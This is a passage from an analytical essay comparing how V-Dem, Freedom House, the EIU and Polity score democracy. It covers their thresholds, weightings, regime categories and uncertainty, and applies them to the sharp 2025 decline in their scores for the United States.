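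The threshold for total change reduces false alarms. The standard deviation of a country's EDI estimate is often around 0.05 or 0.06, so a change of 0.01 could easily be noise. V-Dem treats any total change below 0.05 as noise. Countries with a total change between 0.05 and 0.1 are "near misses", and those that have reached 0.075 go on a watchlist. At the end of 2025, 24 countries were near misses for autocratization, and eight of them, including Portugal, Bulgaria and Russia, were on the watchlist.

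The yearly threshold can lead to missed changes. Imagine three countries that all start with an EDI of 0.80:

- The first loses 0.02 a year for six years and ends at 0.68. It has lost 0.12 in total, so V-Dem counts it as autocratizing.
- The second loses 0.03 a year for three years and then stabilizes at 0.71. It has lost 0.09, so it goes on the watchlist but does not count.
- The third loses 0.009 a year for twenty years and ends at 0.62. It has lost the most, but no single year's fall exceeds 0.01, so an episode never starts.

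Real data are unlikely to show such a smooth decline. Experts tend to give the same rating to a whole period, so a country's score usually stays level and then jumps when several of them change their ratings. A single drop of more than 0.01 is enough to start a possible episode. The greater risk with gradual change is probably that experts never change their ratings.

But the rule can be slow to identify a decline. The 2026 report added ten countries to the list of autocratizers, including Cambodia and Croatia. Cambodia's small yearly losses had added up to a substantial decline, which V-Dem now dates from 2015. It dates Croatia's decline from 2012. Neither country was on the list in 2020. Some of the delay may also come from new experts and revised ratings. V-Dem warns that its counts for the most recent years may rise later for these reasons, as the count for 2021 did.

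Because both thresholds apply to the EDI, the rule also misses any decline confined to the liberal component. When L fell from 0.9 to 0.5 in the imaginary country, its LDI dropped by 0.23, which is more than Mexico's LDI has lost since 2019, and Mexico is one of the ten steepest cases in its group. Yet the imaginary country would not be listed as an autocratizer, because its EDI stayed at 0.774. Such cases must be rare in practice, since governments that weaken courts usually restrict the press as well, and media censorship has increased in 32 of the 44 countries that V-Dem now counts as autocratizing. But a government that relied on AI to escape oversight might have less need to censor anyone.

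An episode also ends when the score stops falling, even if democracy has not recovered. Russia and Turkey are no longer on V-Dem's list of autocratizing countries because they have become stable autocracies. The list can therefore get shorter because autocrats have succeeded. Eleven countries left it in the 2026 report, and V-Dem regards only four of these cases as good news.

### Regime categories

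V-Dem's reports also sort countries into four types, using the Regimes of the World measure that Anna Lührmann and her colleagues published in 2018:

- In a closed autocracy, there are no multiparty elections for the executive.
- In an electoral autocracy, such elections exist, but they are not free and fair enough, or people lack sufficient freedom of expression and association.
- In an electoral democracy, multiparty elections are free and fair, and suffrage, expression and association are satisfactory.
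- A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law.

At the end of 2025 there were 35 closed autocracies, 57 electoral autocracies, 56 electoral democracies and 31 liberal democracies. This classification draws on the EDI and the liberal component but adds separate tests, such as how transparent the laws are and whether people have access to justice. These tests probably explain why Canada, with an LDI of 0.74, counts as an electoral democracy while Italy, with 0.64, counts as a liberal democracy.

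In practice, countries tend to qualify as electoral democracies at an EDI of about 0.5. Malaysia and Bosnia and Herzegovina both score 0.50, but V-Dem classifies Malaysia as a democracy and Bosnia as an autocracy. It puts both in a "grey zone" because their uncertainty intervals cross the boundary. Given all such cases, the world could have from 74 to 95 democracies, with 87 as the best estimate.

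In a commentary in the same Democracy Report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between categories arbitrary and say much the same about the start and end dates of episodes. The Steering Committee has not officially endorsed the categories. A country that crosses a boundary makes headlines, though its score may have moved by only a hundredth of a point. A country can also lose far more without changing category.

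### Average countries and average citizens

In March 2026, V-Dem published two accounts of the same data that gave different impressions. The V-Dem Institute's Democracy Report said that democracy for the average global citizen was back at its 1978 level and that a record 41% of the world's people lived in 44 autocratizing countries. The Steering Committee's statement said that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015, although more had declined than improved.

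Most countries have not changed much, but those in decline far outnumber those improving. Of the 179 countries in the Democracy Report's count, the LDI fell substantially and significantly in 48 between 2015 and 2025 and rose in 15. The other 116, about two thirds, showed no clear change. Under the episode rule, 44 countries are autocratizing, 18 are democratizing and 117 are doing neither.

The comparison with 1978 uses an average that weights each country by its population. India has almost 1.5 billion people, roughly 18% of the world's population, and its LDI has fallen by 0.309 since 2008. This decline lowers the population-weighted world average by about 0.055, but it lowers an average that counts all 179 countries equally by less than 0.002.

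The population-weighted LDI peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has since fallen by 30%, or about 0.12. By a rough calculation, India alone accounts for nearly half of that fall. The unweighted average peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by only 10%, to its 1995 level, though this decline is still statistically significant.

| Weighting of countries | When the world was last at its 2025 level |
|---|---|
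| Equal | 1995 |
| By territory | 1989 |
| By population | 1978 |
| By size of economy | More than 50 years ago |

The report favors weighting by population because democracy is rule by the people, so it matters how many people enjoy it. On this view, progress in the Seychelles does not make up for decline in India. This is a good reason for using the weighted average to measure how much democracy people experience. But that average can fall even when no country has changed, if populations grow faster in autocracies than in democracies. It also gives all Indians the same score, whichever state they live in.

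The four principal investigators prefer to count countries equally. They stand by the data, but find some of the report's conclusions about the global decline "overstated and lacking in nuance". They note that between 2024 and 2025 the average LDI fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and that the change was not statistically significant in 175 of the 179 countries. Equal weighting seems better for estimating how likely a typical democracy is to decline, because each country counts as one case. But it would poorly reflect how many people a change affects. If AI shifted power in only the two or three largest countries, an unweighted world average would barely change.

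The investigators also recommend looking at the EDI's components separately. When they averaged each component across countries, they found that neither suffrage nor the quality of elections in countries that still held them had declined. Freedom of expression and association fell first, mostly because elected leaders attacked them. The score for elected officials fell later, largely because of coups in countries such as Mali, Niger and Myanmar. A fall in the average EDI does not show which components declined.

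## How Freedom House, the EIU and Polity score countries

Freedom House, the EIU and Polity give each answer a fixed number of points and then, for the most part, add the points up. Anyone who had the answers could work out these scores on paper, whereas V-Dem needs a computer to turn its experts' answers into a score. It is therefore easy to calculate how far one changed answer moves a country's total in the three indices, but it is usually much harder to find out why someone changed the answer.

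### Freedom in the World

Freedom House (2026) takes most of its standards from the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and assesses which rights people enjoy in practice. It counts threats to these rights from any source, so an armed group that stops people from voting can lower a country's score just as a government can. According to Freedom House's *FAQ*, a government's actions abroad mainly affect the score of the country where people feel them.

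Analysts answer 25 questions, each worth 0 to 4 points, so the maximum is 100.

| Group of questions | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Political rights: electoral process | 3 | 12 |
| Political rights: pluralism and participation | 4 | 16 |
| Political rights: functioning of government | 3 | 12 |
| Civil liberties: expression and belief | 4 | 16 |
| Civil liberties: association and organisation | 3 | 12 |
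| Civil liberties: rule of law | 4 | 16 |
| Civil liberties: personal autonomy and individual rights | 4 | 16 |

The last group covers travel, property, marriage and exploitation by employers, which few definitions of democracy include. Each main question comes with more specific ones for guidance, such as whether the authorities comply with court decisions, but analysts need not consider them all. An additional question deducts up to 4 points if a government is deliberately changing the ethnic composition of a territory, so the lowest possible total is −4.

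Freedom House asks whether freely elected leaders determine the government's policies, and the score for this question does not normally exceed the average of the scores for the national executive and legislative elections. Suppose all three scores are 4 and a rigged vote lowers both election scores to 2. The score for who determines policy then normally has to fall to 2 as well, so the total drops by 6 instead of 4. Good elections allow a high score on this question but do not guarantee it.

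For each country, an analyst proposes scores after studying news articles, academic work and reports by non-governmental organisations, and consulting contacts. The analyst defends the scores at a regional meeting, where Freedom House's staff and outside advisers also compare them with other countries' scores. Freedom House describes the result as a consensus, but its staff take any final decisions. For the 2026 edition, 134 analysts and 28 advisers covered 195 countries and 13 territories. *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) lists 136 analysts and around 45 advisers, so the number of advisers fell by more than a third between the two editions.

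Freedom House relies on discussion among its analysts, whereas V-Dem's experts never discuss their ratings with one another. Discussion can help analysts avoid mistakes they would have made alone, but it can also lead them to settle on a common view. The published score does not show how much they disagreed at first.

Freedom House also sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. It converts the political rights points and the civil liberties points into separate ratings from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). *Freedom in the World 2016* (2016) contains the conversion tables. Freedom House stopped featuring the ratings in its 2020 edition, but the formula has not changed.

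| Rating | Political rights points | Civil liberties points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–40 | 53–60 |
| 2 | 30–35 | 44–52 |
| 3 | 24–29 | 35–43 |
| 4 | 18–23 | 26–34 |
| 5 | 12–17 | 17–25 |
| 6 | 6–11 | 8–16 |
| 7 | 5 or fewer | 0–7 |

A country is Free if its two ratings average 2.5 or less, Partly Free from 3.0 to 5.0, and Not Free at 5.5 or above. Because status depends on this average, no single cut-off on the 100-point scale separates one category from the next.

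A country with 30 points for political rights and 43 for civil liberties has a total of 73 and ratings of 2 and 3, so it is Free. If an analyst lowers one political rights answer by one point, the total only falls to 72, but the political rights rating becomes 3 and the country becomes Partly Free. Another country could fall from 35 and 52 points to 30 and 44, losing 13 points in all, and keep both its ratings. A country with 30 and 35 points is Free, although its total of 65 is 7 points lower than the first country's total after its downgrade.

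The reversal is possible because the total and the status weight the questions differently. Civil liberties account for up to 60 of the total's 100 points but only half of the status. A researcher who uses the total is in effect using a slightly different index from a journalist who uses the status.

The separate "electoral democracy" label has stricter requirements. A country needs at least 7 of the 12 points for electoral process, 20 of the 40 for political rights and 30 of the 60 for civil liberties. Freedom House added the civil liberties requirement in the 2018 edition. It also dropped a bonus in that edition for traditional monarchies that had no parties or significant elections but consulted the public in some way. This rule change could alter the scores of a very small number of countries.

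Each edition covers the previous calendar year. Freedom House provides scores for every question from 2013 onwards, for the seven groups from 2006, and for the political rights and civil liberties totals from 2003. It used to publish this data in a spreadsheet on its website, but people now have to request it by email. Because of budget constraints, many of the country reports in the last two editions are abridged and explain the scores in less detail. V-Dem's estimates for past years can change with every release, but Freedom House said in 2016 that it did not revise old scores. If its analysts overlooked something in 2008, the 2008 score will presumably never reflect it.

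### The EIU Democracy Index

The Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2023* (2024) measures participation by citizens and a political culture in which losers accept defeat, as well as free elections, civil liberties and a functioning government. Analysts answer 60 questions in five categories. Each answer earns 1 point or 0, and many questions also allow 0.5. The 2024 edition still used 60 indicators, according to Axios' *Global democracy score hits historic low* (2025).

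The EIU converts the points in each category to a score out of 10, and the overall score is the plain average of the five:

category score = 10 × points ÷ number of questions

overall score = sum of the five category scores ÷ 5

An answer counts for more in a category with fewer questions. If one answer changes by half a point in a category with n questions, the category score moves by 5/n and the overall score by 1/n.

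| Category | Questions | Effect of half a point on the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral process and pluralism | 12 | 0.083 |
| Functioning of government | 14 | 0.071 |
| Political participation | 9 | 0.111 |
| Political culture | 8 | 0.125 |
| Civil liberties | 17 | 0.059 |

In the EIU's index, one answer about political culture counts for more than twice as much as one about civil liberties, because the five categories have equal weight but different numbers of questions. The EIU defends the equal weighting by saying that the categories form a coherent whole, but that does not justify weighting a question on culture twice as heavily as one on torture, for example.

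Romania shows what half a point can do. In the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025), it scored 8.25 for electoral process, 5.36 for functioning of government, 5.56 for participation, 3.75 for political culture and 7.06 for civil liberties. The average was 5.99, and the EIU divides countries as follows:

- full democracies score above 8;
- flawed democracies score above 6 and up to 8;
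- hybrid regimes score above 4 and up to 6;
- authoritarian regimes score 4 or less.

The EIU therefore classified Romania as a hybrid regime. In 2025 Romania's score rose to 6.11, and it became a flawed democracy again. The EIU attributes the improvement to strong turnout in the last two national elections, although it had earlier questioned how fair and transparent Romania's elections were. A half-point gain on a single participation question would produce an increase of this size.

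The EIU adds penalties for failures in four areas that it considers critical: free and fair national elections, the safety of voters, freedom from foreign control, and a civil service capable of implementing policy. It deducts an extra point from the category score for a 0 in any of these areas, and an extra half point for a 0.5 on elections or foreign control. If foreign powers came to control a government that had been free of them, the country's score for functioning of government would fall by 0.71 for the question itself and by another 1 for the penalty. Its overall score would fall by 0.34, compared with 0.14 for a full-point loss on an ordinary question in that category.

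Romania's 8.25 for electoral process appears to include a penalty of this kind, since 10.5 points out of 12 would give 8.75. Without the penalty, Romania's overall score for 2024 would have been about 6.09, and it would not have counted as a hybrid regime.

France has also crossed the boundary between flawed and full democracy in both directions. It scored 7.99 in 2024, and half a point more on one civil liberties question would have raised that to 8.05. The EIU rated it a full democracy in 2025, mainly because it judged that personal freedoms had returned to their pre-pandemic level. The EIU acknowledges that many democracies move between the two categories from year to year.

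Where it can, the EIU uses opinion surveys, mainly the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions. Surveys provide most of the answers on participation and political culture, the two categories where each answer has the most weight. For example, a country gets 1 point if more than 70% of people say they have a great deal of choice and control over their lives, 0.5 if 50 to 70% do, and 0 below that. A fall from 71% to 69% therefore lowers the score by half a point, but a further fall to 51% doesn't change it. If a country has no survey, the EIU uses results from similar countries and expert judgment.

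Surveys provide an outside check on analysts, but they measure how people feel, which can improve for reasons that have little to do with democracy. Denmark rose from seventh to third in 2025 because public confidence in the functioning of government increased, which the EIU attributes partly to the government's handling of a dispute with the United States over Greenland. In Sweden, greater confidence in political parties after the country joined NATO offset part of a downgrade for religious tolerance and freedom of religious expression. Readers cannot separate these effects from changes in institutions using the overall score alone.

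Two of the EIU's other choices seem debatable. It gives a point if the legislature is clearly supreme over the other branches of government, citing a strong correlation between legislative dominance and overall measures of democracy. But a correlation is a weak reason to mark down a presidential system designed to keep the branches equal. The EIU also rewards high turnout, though it concedes that people may not vote because they are content.

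The EIU chose a scale with three answers because, it argues, it is extremely difficult to define each number on a scale from 1 to 7 so that one expert's 2 is not another's 3. V-Dem handles this problem of differing thresholds with its measurement model, while the EIU leaves less room for disagreement. This makes the EIU's scale less sensitive. If accountability has serious flaws, the answer is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 as the flaws get worse, until an analyst decides that no sufficient mechanisms are left.

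The EIU uses its own country analysts, but its methodology does not give the number of people who score each country. Its tables give overall and category scores but not the 60 answers behind them. A reader can often work out from a category score how many points a country earned, as with Romania, but not on which questions it earned them. The 2023 edition prints the questions in an appendix, but the contents list of the 2025 edition, published in April 2026, includes no such appendix.

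### Polity

Polity uses a much narrower concept of democracy. According to the *Polity5* users' manual by the political scientists Monty Marshall and Ted Robert Gurr (2020), democracy involves ways for citizens to express preferences about policies and leaders, institutional limits on the executive, and guaranteed civil liberties. But the project does not code civil liberties. It also does not code how many people may vote, so Switzerland has the highest possible score from 1848 onwards, more than a century before Swiss women could vote in national elections.

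Polity's small team of trained coders uses historical sources and written definitions to rate the five components that count towards a country's score. Some ratings earn points on a democracy scale and others on an autocracy scale, each running from 0 to 10. Polity subtracts the autocracy total from the democracy total, which gives a score between −10 and +10.

| Component | Most democratic answer | Most autocratic answer |
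|---|---|---|
| How competitively the chief executive is chosen | +2 | −2 |
| How open the position is to people outside a ruling family or group | +1 | −1 |
| Constraints on the chief executive | +4 | −3 |
| Competitiveness of political participation | +3 | −2 |
| Restrictions on who may organise politically | 0 | −2 |

Scores from +6 to +10 conventionally count as democracies and those from −10 to −6 as autocracies. Polity calls the countries in between anocracies.

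Suppose a country gets the top rating on every Polity component and so scores +10. Its legislature is at least as powerful as its president, which is level 7 on Polity's seven-level scale of executive constraints and earns 4 points. If the legislature weakens but can still block important decisions, the coders may choose level 5, which earns 2 points, and the country's score falls to 8. At level 3, where the president faces only slight to moderate limits, the country earns no democracy points for this component and gets 1 autocracy point. Its score is then 5, which makes it an anocracy even though its elections are still fully competitive. With no limits on the president, the score would be 3.

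Constraints on the executive can move a country's Polity score by 7 of the 20 points between the ends of the scale, more than any other component. Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward found in *Double Take* (1997) that this component largely determined a country's score, and that quite different combinations of answers led to the same number. Polity is perhaps best understood as an index of how far other institutions limit the head of government.

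Polity gives special codes to years when a country has no functioning central government. In the version that most researchers use for statistical work, a collapsed state gets a 0, and the score during a transition moves in equal steps from the old value to the new one. A state that has collapsed into civil war therefore gets the same score as a functioning regime halfway between democracy and autocracy.

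Anyone can download the scores and the codes for every component. The series covers countries with more than half a million people and runs from 1800 to 2018.

### How the three compare

Changing one answer by one level usually moves a Polity score by 5% of its full range, or by 10% if the country crosses from the democracy points to the autocracy points. One point on a Freedom House question moves the total by about 1% of its range, and half a point on an EIU question moves the overall score by 0.6% to 1.25%, before any penalty. Polity scores therefore tend to stay the same for years and then jump, while the other two indices can register smaller changes if someone notices them.

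| | Freedom in the World | EIU Democracy Index | Polity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Political rights and individual freedoms | Rights, participation, political culture and functioning government | Selection of leaders, limits on them and political competition |
| Questions in the score | 25 | 60 | 5 |
| Who scores a country | One analyst, then a review panel | Analysts and survey respondents | In-house coders |
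| Published uncertainty | None | None | None |
| Most detailed scores published | Each question | Each category | Each component |
| Rule for combining answers | Sum, with a separate formula for status | Average of categories, with penalties | Weighted sum |

Polity would be the easiest for outsiders to replicate, because its makers publish detailed definitions and the coded value for every component. Outsiders could dispute a particular Freedom House answer, but they would have to guess which of the guiding questions had influenced it. The EIU does not publish its answers to individual questions, so outsiders would have to guess an answer before they could dispute it.

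### Weights and sums

Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen made the best-known assessment of such indices in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (2002). They examined nine, including *Freedom in the World* and Polity, and looked separately at how each index defined democracy, measured its parts and combined them. They found Freedom House's definition too broad, because it includes things that are not part of democracy, and Polity's too narrow, because it omits the right to vote. They credited Polity with clear and detailed coding rules, and criticised Freedom House's measurement on several counts. They faulted both indices for combining their components without adequate justification.

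Freedom House has since partly addressed this by releasing its scores for individual questions. Its broad scope is easier to defend in a survey of political rights and civil liberties than in a measure of democracy. Polity's creators defend adding component scores by arguing that democracy is a matter of degree and that no single condition is necessary for it.

The objection to adding scores is still serious, because the sum alone could make a country Free even if it held no national elections. Imagine a country with perfect answers to every Freedom House question except five. It loses 12 points because it holds no national elections and has no fair electoral system, and another 8 because its opposition cannot win power at the polls and no freely elected leaders determine policy. It keeps 20 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, which give it ratings of 4 and 1. Their average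 is 2.5, so the formula classifies the country as Free. No such country exists, and analysts would surely give it lower scores on other questions too. It would also fail the test for electoral democracies, which treats elections as indispensable.

Strengths offset weaknesses in real scores too. In the EIU's index for 2024, Israel and Slovenia had almost the same overall scores, 7.80 and 7.82, although Israel scored 5.59 for civil liberties and Slovenia scored 8.53. Israel's higher score for participation, 9.44 against 7.22, offset about three quarters of that gap, and its higher score for political culture, 6.88 against 6.25, offset most of the rest. The two countries had the same scores for electoral process and for functioning of government. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index limits such offsetting by multiplying its components in half of its formula, while the EIU limits it only through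 its penalties.

### Uncertainty

None of the three indices comes with a margin of error, so readers can easily assume that scores of 7.99 and 8.05 reflect a real difference. In *Democracy as a Latent Variable*, Shawn Treier and Simon Jackman (2008) estimated how uncertain Polity's scores were. They treated Polity's components as imperfect signs of an underlying level of democracy, rather than accepting its weights, and estimated that level and its error with a statistical model from the same family as V-Dem's. They found considerable error, which also affected the conclusions of studies that use democracy scores to explain something else, so they considered many researchers too confident in the Polity scale.

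Treier and Jackman's model captures the uncertainty that comes from inferring one trait from a handful of codes, but it assumes the codes themselves are correct. If the coders misjudged how much power a parliament had, that mistake would add to the error Treier and Jackman found. Nobody could do the same calculation for the EIU from published data, because it requires the individual answers, which the EIU does not publish.

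### Political bias

Critics have long accused Freedom House of favouring governments friendly to the United States, and its funding gives them a reason for suspicion. According to an archived online profile, *Freedom House*, the organisation received 66% of its funding from the US government in 2006 and 86% in 2016. The funding shows only that bias is possible, and researchers have compared Freedom House's scores with other ratings to test for actual bias.

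Nils Steiner (2016), in *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias*, found strong evidence that, before 1988, Freedom House rated American allies more generously than other indices did. The evidence for later years was weaker and less consistent. Scott Mainwaring, Daniel Brinks and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán (2001), in *Classifying Political Regimes in Latin America*, concluded that political considerations had affected Freedom House's scores for left-wing governments, and that some scores had changed because the criteria had changed.

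The timing of Steiner's result fits the history of the survey. Until 1989 it was largely the work of one man, Raymond Gastil, a specialist in regional studies who had designed its method. A larger team then took over. But such comparisons show only that Freedom House differs from other indices in a pattern related to American alliances, and the other indices might have biases of their own.

Freedom House replies that it vets its analysts for political bias, asks them to base any score change on events confirmed by reputable sources, and has other people review every score. It answers the charge that it imposes Western values by saying that its standards come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and that people everywhere want these rights. That is a reasonable defence of the standards, but it does not show that analysts apply them equally strictly to allies and opponents. The review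 process is more relevant to that concern, but the recent fall in the number of outside advisers makes it less reassuring.

### How closely the indices agree

Makers and users of democracy indices often point out that the indices correlate highly, even though they define and measure democracy differently. In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy: A New Approach* (2011), Michael Coppedge, John Gerring and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.88 between Polity's scores and Freedom House's political rights ratings. It fell to 0.78 when they left out the countries with Freedom House's best rating, and to 0.63 when they also left out those with the second-best. They were arguing for the new index that became V-Dem, so they had an interest in finding fault with the old ones, and leaving out one end of a scale lowers most correlations. But the figures do show that much of the agreement came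 from countries such as Sweden and Canada, about which hardly anyone disagreed.

Even a high correlation does not make two indices interchangeable. In *Correlation Versus Interchangeability*, Gretchen Casper and Claudiu Tufis (2003) ran the same statistical analyses with different, highly correlated measures of democracy and got different results. Munck and Verkuilen also cautioned that indices may agree partly because their makers rely on the same sources. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

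Ratings also differ for well-known democracies. V-Dem puts Italy in a higher regime category than Canada for 2025, but the EIU ranks Canada ninth and classifies Italy as a flawed democracy.

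## What the indices recorded for the United States in 2025

V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU all lowered their scores for the United States in 2025, but V-Dem's score fell six to nine times as far as the other two, measured as a share of each index's scale. The year is a useful test of the indices because the president's power grew quickly while elections continued. Donald Trump returned to office in January and, according to the V-Dem Institute, signed 225 executive orders during the year, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor issues. His administration withheld money that Congress had appropriated, fired the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies and refused to follow some court orders.

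The scores below for Freedom House and the EIU come from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy in 2025*. The last row gives the experts' average rating from Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). The project has asked experts and the public to rate American democracy since 2017.

| Measure | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale |
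|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's LDI (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% |
| V-Dem's EDI (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Bright Line Watch's experts (0 to 100) | 67 | 58 | 9% |
| Freedom in the World (0 to 100) | 84 | 81 | 3% |
| EIU Democracy Index (0 to 10) | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% |

### Where V-Dem's scores fell

The LDI fell about three times as much in the United States as in any other country that year, according to V-Dem's Steering Committee. The 68% credibility interval for 2025 runs from 0.51 to 0.62, so even its upper end is well below the estimate for 2024. The United States ranked 51st of 179 countries. V-Dem has LDI scores for 25,464 country-years (one country in one year) going back to 1789, and only 36 show a larger one-year drop. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

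The EDI fell less, to 0.74 (interval 0.69 to 0.79), which ranked the United States 46th. That index has had 163 larger one-year drops.

The Institute's report gives scores for the components. The earlier scores are from 2023 or 2024, depending on the component.

| Component | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
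| Equality before the law and individual liberty | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Suffrage and elected officials did not change at all, and the clean elections component hardly moved.

Two individual indicators of oversight fell especially far. Experts' rating of how likely Congress would be to investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the executive fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. The other indicator fell from 3.2 to 1.4. The Institute describes both as measures of congressional oversight, but the Steering Committee explains that the second concerns bodies other than the legislature, so the firing of the inspectors general may have contributed to its fall. Indicators of government censorship of the media, harassment of journalists, and academic and cultural freedom also worsened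 substantially.

By an estimate from V-Dem's formulas, pressure on the media and other critics lowered the LDI almost as much as the weakening of Congress, the courts and civil liberties did. If suffrage and elected officials both score the maximum of 1, freedom of expression accounts for more than 0.08 of the EDI's fall of 0.10. The EDI's fall alone would have lowered the LDI by about 0.10. The published LDI scores imply that the liberal component fell from about 0.89 to about 0.74, which alone would have lowered the LDI by about 0.09.

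### Election ratings from 2024

V-Dem carries its ratings of fraud, voter intimidation and similar matters forward until the next election, so those for 2025 describe the November 2024 elections, which the Institute considers free and fair. These ratings make up nearly all of the clean elections component, which was probably about 0.90 in both 2024 and 2025, judging by the published EDI.

V-Dem did not ask for new ratings of election quality for 2025, which limited how far the EDI could fall. In March 2025 Trump signed an order requiring proof of citizenship from people registering to vote, although courts blocked much of it. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, lost so many members that it could not carry out many of its duties. Neither event could lower V-Dem's existing ratings of election quality.

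The next national elections are the November 2026 midterms. On V-Dem's usual schedule, experts will rate them early in 2027 and the scores will appear that March. If the clean elections component fell from 0.90 to 0.70 and nothing else changed, the EDI would drop from 0.74 to about 0.65 and the LDI from 0.57 to about 0.50.

It is reasonable not to rate an election that has not happened, but someone who reads that election quality "did not change" in 2025 could easily conclude that experts looked for a change and found none.

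### Why Freedom House and the EIU recorded smaller falls

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) lowered three answers by one point each:

- whether elected leaders determine policy fell from 3 to 2, because of gridlock in Congress and the president's claims to act alone;
- safeguards against corruption fell from 3 to 2, because of weaker enforcement and the president's conflicts of interest;
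- freedom to express personal views fell from 4 to 3, because of reprisals for political speech, including efforts to punish non-citizens.

The resulting score of 81 is the country's lowest since Freedom House introduced its 100-point scale in 2002, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). Freedom House notes in its press release that no other country in the Free category lost more points in 2025. The United States is still Free, with 32 points for political rights and 49 for civil liberties. These scores give it a rating of 2 in both areas, and it would have to lose at least nine more points to become Partly Free.

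Freedom House and V-Dem seem to largely agree about what happened. Freedom House describes threats against broadcasters' licences, new restrictions on reporters at the Department of Defense, and 188 assaults on journalists, up from fewer than 90 the year before. Yet its score for free and independent media stayed at 3 out of 4. Its scores for academic freedom, due process and judicial independence also stayed at 3, despite long accounts of government pressure on universities and courts. Freedom House can lower a score only by whole points. V-Dem's estimate can move part of the way toward a lower rating if, for example, two of five experts lower theirs.

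The two indices also weight the relationship between president and Congress very differently. In Freedom House's index, it mainly affects the question about who determines policy, which is worth 4 of the 100 points. If Congress lost all influence and Freedom House cut the score for that question to 0, the total would fall only to 79. V-Dem, by contrast, has a whole component on legislative constraints.

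The Century Foundation's *United States Democracy Meter 2025 Scoring* (2026) gives the United States 57 points out of 100. The score for state institutions fell from 22 to 10 out of 30 in one year. The score for whether the executive stays within its constitutional limits fell from 3 to 1 out of 4.

Freedom House's questions on elections have a time lag similar to V-Dem's. Two ask whether the current president and members of Congress won free and fair elections, so their scores, both 4, still depend mostly on 2024. A third asks whether electoral laws are fair, and analysts can lower that score in any year. In 2025 several states redrew their congressional districts to favour one party, but the score stayed at 3.

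Freedom House's entry also describes a private individual gaining power. Elon Musk, the world's richest person, spent more than $280 million on the 2024 campaigns of Trump and his allies. Trump then put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency, which tried to take control of agencies' databases and spending systems. Musk also used X, the social media platform he owns, to threaten members of Congress with well-funded challengers. Freedom House's analysts noted this new concentration of influence under their questions on outside domination of politics and on government transparency, but left both scores at 3. Money already had a large role in American politics, so the earlier scores may have allowed for some of this influence.

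The EIU moved the United States from 28th to 34th place. It still classifies the country as a "flawed democracy", but with its lowest score since the index began in 2006. Lowering two or three answers by half a point each, depending on the category, would reduce the overall score by 0.2, though outsiders cannot tell which answers changed. The two categories that rely mostly on opinion surveys make up 40% of the overall score, and survey answers may not change when Congress becomes weaker.

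The indices had also changed at different times before 2025. From 2021 to 2024 the EIU's score stayed at 7.85, while the LDI rose from 0.76 to 0.79 and then fell to 0.75. Freedom House's score had already fallen seven points, from 90 in 2015 to 83 in 2020, more than twice the three points it lost in 2025.

### Polity's earlier downgrade

Polity has no score for 2025, but the most recent statements by its publisher, the Center for Systemic Peace, are the harshest of all. According to the Pew Research Center, the U.S. Polity score fell from +10 in 2015 to +5 in 2020, one point below the threshold for a democracy. In January 2025 the publisher wrote that the country was "at the cusp of autocracy".

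This cannot be a judgment on the whole year, since Trump returned to office only that month. Polity also uses a narrower concept that leaves out civil liberties, so a broad range of surviving freedoms cannot offset the loss of limits on a president, as it can in Freedom House's total.

### Bright Line Watch's surveys during the year

Bright Line Watch's experts rate American democracy as a whole, without a formula, and can respond to events within months. Their average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025 and 53 in April, the lowest since the surveys began. According to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), it had stayed between 60 and 70 throughout Trump's first term and Joe Biden's presidency. Almost all of the fall came within about three months of the inauguration, which a yearly score cannot show.

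The rating was 54 in September 2025, 58 in the winter survey, 57 in February and March 2026, and 60 in July. The first answers to the winter survey averaged 60, and Bright Line Watch suggests that effective competition in the 2025 off-year elections may have been one reason. V-Dem's election indicators could not reflect those elections.

Bright Line Watch's *U.S. democracy before the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers a survey of 492 political scientists conducted from 3 to 17 October 2026. It calls the recovery partial and reports growing concern that the federal government will interfere in the midterms. V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU have not scored 2026, so it is not yet known whether they will record a similar recovery.

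### "Unprecedented" or "considerable"

The Institute's report says American democracy is being dismantled at a speed "unprecedented in modern history". It carries a disclaimer that its views are those of its authors and not an official position of the V-Dem project. The Steering Committee's statement calls the changes "considerable one-year drops" and "by far, the largest drops in United States history". It also gives the uncertainty intervals and the number of larger drops elsewhere.

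Larger drops occurred in 36 country-years, so "unprecedented" is not literally true. Marina Nord, who co-wrote the report, discussed such cases with Abramsky (2026) in *The Rapid and “Unprecedented” Collapse of American Democracy*. Most followed a military coup or an invasion, but she named Germany in 1933, where Hitler dismantled democracy from within in 53 days.

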